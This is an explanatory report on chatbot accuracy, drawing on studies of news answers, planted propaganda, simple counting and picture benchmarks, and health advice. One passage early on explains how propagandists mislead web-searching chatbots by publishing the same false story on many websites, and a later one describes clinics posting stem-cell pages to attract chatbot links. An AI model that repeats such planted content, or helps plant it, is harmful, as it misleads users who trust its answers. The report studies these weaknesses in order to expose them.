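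Rules and rates can be harder for chatbots to get right than well-known facts such as the name of the pope, because they often change without much news coverage. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked how to calculate capital gains tax, Copilot and Google's AI Overview gave rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT advised someone tracing a lost pension to contact the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. People who ask such questions usually don't know the current rules, so they would be unlikely to suspect either answer.

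Some of the pages that chatbots retrieve were false from the start. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that chatbots have presented satire as fact, as Google's AI Overview did with a story about microscopic bees. Other pages are meant to deceive. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a claim that a Russian influence operation had made up. Six of the ten repeated it, according to The Decoder.

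Propagandists can mislead chatbots that search the web by publishing the same false story on many websites. A search for the story's distinctive words then returns mostly their pages, and reliable news outlets may have written nothing about it because the event never happened. A model that treats agreement between pages as evidence will count these copies as support for the story.

### The broadcasters' study

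The broadest test of chatbots on ordinary news questions is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published with the BBC in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about current affairs to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists then rated more than 3,000 replies on accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. Many of the questions were ones any reader might ask, such as questions about the pope and bird flu.

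Overall, 45% of the replies had at least one significant problem. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) breaks this down:

| Significant problem | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Factual accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |

A reply could have several problems, so the categories overlap. If minor faults count too, 81% of replies had some problem, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

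The 20% figure for accuracy is the closest to a rate of confident factual errors, but it is an approximation. It includes invented details and outdated information, and the journalists did not have to judge whether a reply expressed enough doubt. A companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists an over-confident tone as a separate fault.

Many of the sourcing problems came from Gemini. It had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its replies, while the other three chatbots were all below 25%, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. If each of the four chatbots gave a quarter of the replies, the other three averaged about 17%.

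A chatbot's answer can be true even when the page it links to doesn't mention the fact. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. Google replied that an overview sometimes combines several pages.

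Some sourcing errors, however, mislead people about facts. A chatbot may attribute a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it, and a reader who trusts the broadcaster has little reason to doubt the claim.

The BBC had published its own smaller study in February 2025. Tech.co's *Half of AI Answers About News Contain ‘Significant Issues’* reports that 51% of the replies in that study had significant problems. One ChatGPT reply described a Hamas leader as active months after his death, according to The Decoder. The drop to 45% in the second study suggests modest progress at best, because that study covered many more countries and languages. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

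### Ordinary news questions in 2026

In a 2026 study, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots often gave biased or inaccurate information with misleading confidence.

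The two studies' error rates are not directly comparable, so they don't show that accuracy fell between the studies. The 36% covers only elections and counts every factual error, while the broadcasters' 20% covers all their topics and counts only significant errors. Forum AI's higher figure, that 90% of the election answers failed, combines accuracy with bias and the choice of sources.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked the repeated replies to 22 of the questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reported in October 2026 that the chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

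The results were better than the other two studies might suggest. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several made a similar mistake about place, giving a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

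Asking the same question daily can also reveal errors that a single test would miss. Search results change, and a model's choice of words is partly random, so a chatbot may answer it correctly one day and wrongly the next. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a case where one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

### NewsGuard's tests of false claims

NewsGuard measures how often chatbots repeat known false claims. It keeps a catalogue of false stories spreading online and turns some of them into questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The catalogue favours controversial topics and frequent targets of propagandists.

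NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten chatbots in its August 2025 test repeated the false claims 35% of the time, compared with 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The values marked ≈ in the table are calculated from these figures, assuming that a chatbot challenged the claim whenever it neither repeated it nor declined to answer.

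| | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Challenged the claim | Repeated the claim, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | ≈51% | ≈26% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | ≈65% | 35% |

NewsGuard attributes these errors to a trade-off that came with web search. In 2024, chatbots often declined to answer, either citing their knowledge cutoff or refusing to discuss a sensitive subject. After they gained web search, they answered every question, but sometimes relied on unreliable pages.

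Fewer refusals can explain about half of the rise from 18% to 35%. If the chatbots had answered every question in 2024, and repeated the false claim as often as they did on the questions they answered, the 2024 rate would have been 26%. Bad search results may explain the remaining rise, but the chatbots may also have been declining the hardest questions in 2024, or the false claims of 2025 may have been more convincing.

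When people asked about false stories, the chatbots challenged the claims more often in 2025 than in 2024, but they also gave false answers more often.

The change varied by product. The Decoder reports that Perplexity challenged every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Claude repeated 10% and Gemini about 17%, the lowest rates in the 2025 test. All the chatbots that struggled could already search the web or had gained that ability, so the quality of the results a chatbot retrieves and how it weighs them seem to matter more than whether it can search.

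By January 2026 the average had dropped from 35% to just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That test covered eleven chatbots but only ten false claims. A single claim that every chatbot got wrong would add ten percentage points to the average, so the drop could partly reflect an easier set of claims.

### Foreign propaganda in July 2026

NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard ran a more detailed test in July 2026. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, which makes an error more likely. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and the leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots in the test rejected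 that premise.

NPR counted a reply as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the beginning, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. The other quarter includes muddled replies as well as complete failures, so the chatbots simply repeated the propaganda less often than that.

One of the muddled replies came from Meta AI, which was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a story. The source was a fake video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph, which someone who reads only the first few lines would miss.

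The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries challenged most of the false stories, Bing's failed to challenge most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also checked ordinary search results, which it counted as failing when all the relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. They failed to offer any challenge more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries.

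Retrieved sources again seemed to matter, as Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in its unsuccessful replies than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher, has found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NPR asked its questions only in English, so the results may not hold for other languages. In a study in *Nature*, models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, which the researchers attribute to the government's influence over Chinese-language media.

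Google said many of the "failed" replies gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said it encourages people to check the sources, while Meta and Anthropic pointed to their continuing work on safeguards and response quality. OpenAI referred to its published guidelines, which call for evidence from reliable sources.

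Google is right that such tests do not measure everyday accuracy. If 2% of someone's news questions concerned a planted story and a chatbot repeated the story in 28% of those cases, it would repeat planted stories in about one of every 180 news questions. Any mistakes on the other questions, such as outdated facts, would add to that. The risk is much greater for someone who has just seen a false story on social media and asks a chatbot whether it is true.

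After the test, Google updated some of its answers, and Bing stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft. These changes fix known errors but are weak evidence that either product would handle new false stories better.

### Breaking news and fake images

In the first hours after an event, chatbots may have almost no reliable text to retrieve, because rumours spread faster than reporters can check them. Jan D. Walter, a journalist at DW, notes that chatbots are more likely to fail on new false reports and do better once fact checks appear.

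Pictures are a particular problem because AI tools can link them to events they do not show. After a stabbing attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in 2025, people shared unrelated images and clips. The Independent reports that an AI summary in Google Lens, which searches by picture, linked the attack to an almost certainly AI-generated video of a confrontation on a train. For another inauthentic image, the summary described the real attack mostly correctly but wrongly said that the image showed it.

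The same tool had failed on older material. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches using stills from misleading videos that the charity had already checked, including clips supposedly from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. For at least ten of the clips, the AI summary did not recognise the fake or made some other false claim. In four cases it repeated the claim that had spread with the clip.

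Chatbots can also struggle to identify real photographs. Columbia Journalism Review describes a 2025 test in which seven models had to give the location, date and photographer of news pictures. Only 14 of 280 replies got all three right. The newest ChatGPT model did best, succeeding just over a quarter of the time. The standard was strict, since a model could recognise the event and still fail by naming the wrong photographer.

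Even a published fact check doesn't always prevent an error. In an analysis from August 2026, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing its own articles about them. Multiple models gave false information at both stages. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and supposed quarrels in the royal family.

A chatbot may miss a correction because its search doesn't find it, or it may find the correction and give it too little weight. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* suggests that failing to find the correction is the larger problem. When researchers gave models summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, along with the claims they had to judge, the best set-up's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But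 the researchers had chosen a reliable collection in advance. A chatbot answering a question about breaking news has to find the right page among many bad ones, and that page may not exist yet.

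## Easy questions about counting, pictures and simple rules

Chatbots get some questions wrong even when the question or an attached picture contains everything needed to answer it. One question in Humanity's First Exam, a test that Google published in November 2026, shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue and blue). Both are easy for people, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several companies failed them.

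A chatbot that can solve a hard problem may still fail at an easy one that people expect it to manage. What makes a question easy for a person, such as being able to glance at a picture, may not help a chatbot.

### How text and pictures reach a model

Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a number, so the model doesn't receive individual letters. "Strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry", and those three numbers don't show how many times the letter r occurs. The model has to rely on what it learned in training about how the tokens are spelled, or write the word out letter by letter and count. Older chatbots often answered that "strawberry" has two r's. Models that reason before they answer usually spell the word out, so they make this mistake less often.

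Software typically converts pictures in a similar way, cutting each one into small squares and turning each square into a list of numbers that roughly describes what is there. These numbers may be enough for a model to recognise steaming mugs on a table, but not to match each wisp of steam to its mug. To answer the question about the mugs, the model has to separate the front ones from the back ones, check each for steam and count each once. The question about the neon sign is harder still, because the model has to find a letter by its position in a word and then match it to a colour.

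A model may also answer a familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. Many web pages explain that a pound of bricks and a pound of feathers weigh the same. A model may give that answer even when asked to compare a pound of bricks with two pounds of feathers. Humanity's First Exam tests for related weaknesses with tasks in which a model must apply a rule to symbols while ignoring their meaning, or follow an instruction that goes against its usual way of writing.

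A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of these general explanations applies. A miscount of the mugs could come from an imprecise description of the picture or from a learned association between coffee and steam.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several generations of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, all older than today's, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text. The models did worse on questions that people find harder, but they still got some of the easiest ones wrong. The newer models in the study had improved mostly on the hard questions. They were also less likely to decline to answer, so more of their failures were wrong answers.

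### Humanity's First Exam

The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, covering 20 basic skills. Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Kelly and colleagues gave the questions to 18 models. On a single try, the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly. They also solved every family when they needed to succeed only once in four tries. When all four tries had to succeed, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

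The paper's strict score, "family pass^4", measures whether a model solves a simple task consistently, both when the same question is repeated and when the question changes slightly. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model gets four tries at each of the four questions in a family and earns credit only if all 16 answers are right.

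The team collected six answers to each question, so the score is presumably an average over all the ways of choosing four of the six, as in the earlier measure it builds on. Only five of the 15 possible sets of four leave out any given answer. A model that made one mistake in six tries would then lose two-thirds of its credit for the family.

A small error rate grows quickly under such a standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. If each try had the same 97.8% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right would be:

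- 0.978⁴ ≈ 91% for four tries
- 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% for sixteen tries

Astra's actual score was 92.4%, much better than 70%, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. If they all fell within the 7.6% of families that it failed, it got more than a quarter of the answers in those families wrong. A user can't tell in advance which questions belong to the unreliable families, because they look as easy as the others.

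The single-try figure is the relevant one for someone who asks a chatbot one simple question, but the strict score matters more when software repeats a task many times or one step depends on another. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks with many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, with no chance to correct a mistake, a 23-step task would fail slightly more often than it succeeded.

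Other well-known models had lower strict scores, including 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Faisal. The weakest model solved over 98% of the families at least once in four tries, but its strict score was only 18.6% because it seldom answered correctly every time.

### How the questions were chosen

The models' accuracy on easy questions in general is probably higher than the 96% to 98%, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had gotten wrong. They started from social media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. In May and June 2026 they tried each seed question four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and a leading model's failure would seem absurd.

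People also get some of these questions wrong. At least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but their average accuracy was 90.8%, lower than the leading models' on a single try. The strict standard would be hard for people to meet too. If someone had a 90.8% chance of getting each question right and their mistakes were independent, they would answer all four in a family correctly only about 68% of the time, even with one try at each. The results are still a useful warning about where models fail, because people and models may make mistakes on different questions.

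### Errors in reading pictures

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%. If the models tried every question equally often, they were about twice as likely to get a question wrong when it had a picture.

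Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. A model can count the letters in a word by spelling it out in its reasoning. But if its description of a picture treats two mugs as one, reasoning about that description won't reveal the second mug.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on another set of visual questions. Its 2,876 questions include, for example, how many eggs three trays can hold. Three people working independently all had to answer each question correctly. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, got 65.6% of the questions right in at least one of three tries. It solved 83.4% of the questions about telling fine details apart but only 27.5% of those about counting, the highest counting score of the eight.

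Here again, the scores are lower because of the choice of questions. Su and colleagues removed those that models already answered reliably, so the error rate of nearly three-quarters on counting overstates how often chatbots miscount in everyday use. The differences between skills are more informative than the overall percentages, and suggest that skill at one visual task is weak evidence of skill at another.

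Models have even more trouble with what a picture implies but doesn't show directly. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 522 questions about images and video clips, such as whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars. They kept a question only if all reviewers agreed on the answer. People got 93.1% right, while the best of 25 models, again GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Its score dropped to 6.6% without the pictures, so it was clearly using them.

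Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. In 53% of them, the model had missed or misread something visible, and in 41% it had wrongly inferred something the picture didn't show. Only 5% were failures of logic in which the model had the facts right. A chatbot's explanation can therefore be logical and still start from a mistake about the picture.

### Trick questions in text

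Models have made much more progress on everyday reasoning in text. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording, none of which requires specialist knowledge. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% when it was among the newest models. An older version of the SimpleBench leaderboard lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview first, with 76.4%. Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9% in June 2026, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

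The leading models now score above the human baseline of 83.7% on SimpleBench. The website Tabbit lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. On SimpleBench's page, the statement that people outperform every model tested is crossed out.

The baseline comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Its margin of error is about five percentage points, so the models' three-point lead could be due to the choice of people and questions. But a gap of more than 40 points has closed, and trick wording no longer reliably causes the strongest chatbots to give wrong answers, though it may still do so with free or small models.

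### Errors that change and errors that stay

Some errors come and go between tries, as in Full Fact's daily test, so asking again can expose them. Asking again can't reveal a stable error, which the chatbot repeats every time, and may even make the wrong answer seem more trustworthy.

A study described in Washington State University's *AI gets a D* measured how inconsistent ChatGPT's answers are. Mesut Cicek and his colleagues took 719 hypotheses from papers published in business journals since 2021 and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether research had supported each one. These questions are much harder than counting mugs, but each answer is either true or false, so any change between repeats is easy to see.

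The free version of ChatGPT-3.5 answered 76.5% correctly in 2024, and the free ChatGPT-5 mini answered 80% correctly in 2025. Random guessing would get 50%, so the 2025 score is 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score, which the university compares to a low D.

Even that comparison may overstate ChatGPT's ability. It correctly identified only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, so it nearly always answered "true". If that figure comes from the 2025 test, unsupported hypotheses made up at most 24% of the total, since otherwise more than 20% of the answers would have been wrong. A program that always answered "true" would then have scored at least 76%. Journals tend to publish hypotheses that the data supported, so "true" is usually the right answer, and a model can score well without judging the hypotheses.

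ChatGPT was consistently right on 73% of the hypotheses. For several others it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. If the 73% and the 80% come from the same test, the remaining 27% of hypotheses contributed only 7 of the 80 percentage points, and ChatGPT was right on them about a quarter of the time. It must then have been wrong about many of them on most or all of the ten tries, so repeating the question would have given little or no warning. Neither model is current, and the study tested only ChatGPT, although Cicek reports comparable results from similar tests of other AI tools.

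Chatbots seem to fail many questions about pictures consistently. In HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra failed about a third of the questions on all three tries, though it may have given a different wrong answer each time. Different models also tend to fail in the same way. When at least five models failed a question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, according to Guo and colleagues.

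Elorian, one of the two companies behind that test, gives some examples in its post *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). In one, chatbots were shown a photograph of a long shelf of law journals and asked whether two more white books would fit. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three tries that there was too little space.

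## Open-ended health questions

Many health questions have no single right answer. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) gives a typical example: "Which supplements are best for overall health?" A model can recall the settled answer to a closed question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, because that answer appears on thousands of pages. To answer the question about supplements, a model has to choose which ones to include, how strongly to recommend them and which warnings to add. Web pages on the subject contradict each other, and the reply will contain many claims, any of which may be wrong.

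The right answer may also depend on something the user hasn't mentioned. A supplement that is harmless for most people may be unsafe for someone who is pregnant or taking certain medicines.

### How errors add up in a long answer

Suppose each claim in an answer has the same chance *e* of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error is then 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

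| Chance that a single claim is wrong | Answer with 10 claims has an error | Answer with 30 claims has an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% |

GPT-5 made about thirty claims when asked to describe a well-known river, so that number is realistic for a long answer. A model that gets 98% of its claims right could therefore make at least one mistake in nearly half of its long answers.

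Errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a question may get several claims wrong at once. Fewer answers would then contain an error than if errors were independent, but those answers would contain more of them. Answers with 30 claims and a 2% error rate would still average 0.6 errors each. Many of these errors would be harmless, but this average doesn't include missing warnings, which can matter more than a wrong detail.

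*Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots' performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* reports a test in which chatbots planned intravenous feeding for critically ill adults. They did fairly well on energy and protein but much worse on electrolytes and micronutrients, and every plan had at least one significant safety issue. Few members of the public would ask for such a plan, but a diet or exercise programme also has many parts that all need to be right.

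### Sellers among the sources

Stem cells are one subject on which web pages conflict. Researchers are studying them as a treatment for several conditions, while clinics already sell unproven versions. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, 23.4% of which led to businesses selling treatments.

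| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The researchers had asked about stem cells, but about 17% of the commercial links led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an unrelated therapy for autistic people. They believe the clinics had published pages on stem cells to attract people searching for that topic.

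The study counted sources and did not measure how many answers were wrong. A chatbot can cite a clinic and still describe the evidence correctly. But a clinic's page may use scientific language to exaggerate a treatment's benefits, and a chatbot that repeats it presents the exaggeration as fact.

### The BMJ Open study

The best-known comparison of open-ended and closed health questions appeared in the journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, with ten on each of five subjects that attract misinformation. Closed questions typically had one correct answer that matched the scientific consensus, while open-ended ones usually called for a list.

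Two experts on each subject rated the answers. According to BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, they called an answer problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly use an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They considered whether the answer was accurate, whether it was complete, and whether it gave unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones. The ratings therefore cover more than confident factual errors.

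The experts rated 19.6% of the answers highly problematic and 30% somewhat problematic. The values marked ≈ below are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Rating | Open-ended (125 answers) | Closed (125 answers) | All (250 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly problematic | 40 (32%) | ≈9 (7%) | 49 (19.6%) |
| Somewhat problematic | ≈34 (27%) | ≈41 (33%) | 75 (30%) |
| Not problematic | 51 (41%) | ≈75 (60%) | 126 (50.4%) |

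Highly problematic answers were more than four times as common for open-ended questions as for closed-ended ones, but somewhat problematic answers were slightly less common. The format may not explain the whole difference, because questions with a settled answer tend to concern better-researched topics than questions that ask for a list of supplements or clinics.

The subject also made a difference. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* gives the average standardised score for each one, where lower is better:

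| Subject | Score |
|---|---|
| Vaccines | −2.57 |
| Cancer | −2.12 |
| Stem cells | +1.25 |
| Athletic performance | +3.74 |
| Nutrition | +4.35 |

According to Eickhoff, about a quarter of the answers were problematic even on vaccines and cancer. He suggests that chatbots did better on these topics because the research is extensive and well organised, whereas online advice about nutrition and fitness is contradictory and based on thinner evidence.

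The five chatbots did not differ significantly overall. Eickhoff reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. (BMJ Group's press release applies the 58% only to highly problematic answers, but Grok would then have given 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers, which is hard to reconcile with such similar results.) Grok nevertheless linked to the fewest sellers in the stem-cell study, so a chatbot's choice of sources isn't a reliable guide to the quality of its answers.

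The chatbots declined only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The other answers were consistently confident and had few caveats. The researchers also asked for lists of ten scientific references. The lists had a median completeness score of 40%, and none of the 25 was fully accurate, partly because the chatbots had invented some of the papers.

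These rates probably overstate the risk of error on ordinary questions, because the researchers worded their prompts to push the models towards misinformation or bad advice. They also tested free versions from February 2025, which newer models have replaced. Eickhoff argues that the test still resembled real use, since most people use free versions and few word their health questions carefully. That supports testing free versions, but it doesn't make deliberately misleading questions typical. The gap between open-ended and closed questions is stronger evidence than the overall rate, because the researchers designed both kinds to draw out bad answers.

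### What gets lost between chatbot and user

A chatbot that can produce the right answer may still fail to help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom were given descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health sites.

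Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, those odds would mean that about 47% of the control group did. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

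The researchers searched the conversations to find out where the information was lost:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. A doctor would normally ask about missing symptoms, since patients may not know which ones matter.

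Participants also missed correct information in the models' replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but about half as many of the participants' final answers named one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

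The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model advised someone in Britain to call both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed errors and redirected the conversation.

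Other research suggests that missing details matter. Eickhoff describes a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which 21 leading models failed to suggest the right set of possible conditions more than 80% of the time when given only basic details such as age, sex and symptoms. With examination findings and test results, their accuracy rose above 90%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes researchers who concluded that doctors keep several possibilities open, while language models "collapse prematurely into single answers".

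The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. The participants were acting out a written case, without the worry or physical sensations of a real illness. The cases were common conditions that many people know something about. Newer models would probably do better when given the full description, but Bean and colleagues caution that the people using them may not get better results.

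### Newer models on HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests how well models reply to health questions in realistic conversations. According to The Decoder, doctors helped create 5,000 conversations in 49 languages and wrote about 48,000 marking criteria, almost ten per conversation. A criterion might require the reply to include a particular fact or avoid jargon. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the points earned out of the maximum possible (HTN, 2025). GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

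A reply can lose points by leaving out a warning, failing to ask a necessary question or being hard to understand, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of the claims were false.

In 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 32.0% for GPT-4o, one of the models in the *Nature Medicine* trial, and 59.8% for its reasoning model o3. On the hardest conversations, GPT-4o scored zero and o3 31.6%. Later scores are adjusted for length so that a model can't gain points just by writing more. LLMReference's *HealthBench* lists length-adjusted scores of 55.8% to 57.0% in June 2026, which are not comparable with the 2025 figures.

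On HealthBench Professional, a harder test of clinical tasks, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7%, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, or 59.0% in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed length-adjusted scores of 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also listed 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the company later revised Astra's HealthBench results because it had set up the test incorrectly.

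Free chatbots have improved too. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated replies by GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users can access, above replies written by other physicians. The model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when necessary. According to the company's automatic monitoring, the share of health replies with a possible factual problem also fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI doesn't give the rates themselves, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. That difference matters because more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

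OpenAI built these tests and ran them on its own models, but the improvement is large and the BMJ Open percentages are probably well out of date. The tests measure less of what people do with the answers. HealthBench grades a model's reply to the last message in a written conversation, so it can't show whether a real user would have left out a symptom or ignored the right suggestion. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results on each case did not predict how well people would do.

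### Questions that chatbots answer well

Chatbots do best on clear questions that doctors and health agencies have answered many times. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven vaccination myths, even when the user claimed to believe them. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found that Copilot and Gemini gave highly accurate answers to patients' questions about cancer drugs, including recently approved ones, but that these answers were only moderately complete.

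Chatbots can also make fewer mistakes than experts. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, classed 5.4% of chatbots' answers as incorrect, compared with 17.3% of experts' answers. Half of the chatbots' incorrect answers were potentially harmful or misleading.

Error rates on open-ended health questions still vary between chatbots. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested four chatbots on questions about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an inaccurate or misleading statement in 4 of 11 answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. The study found no potentially harmful advice from any of the four.

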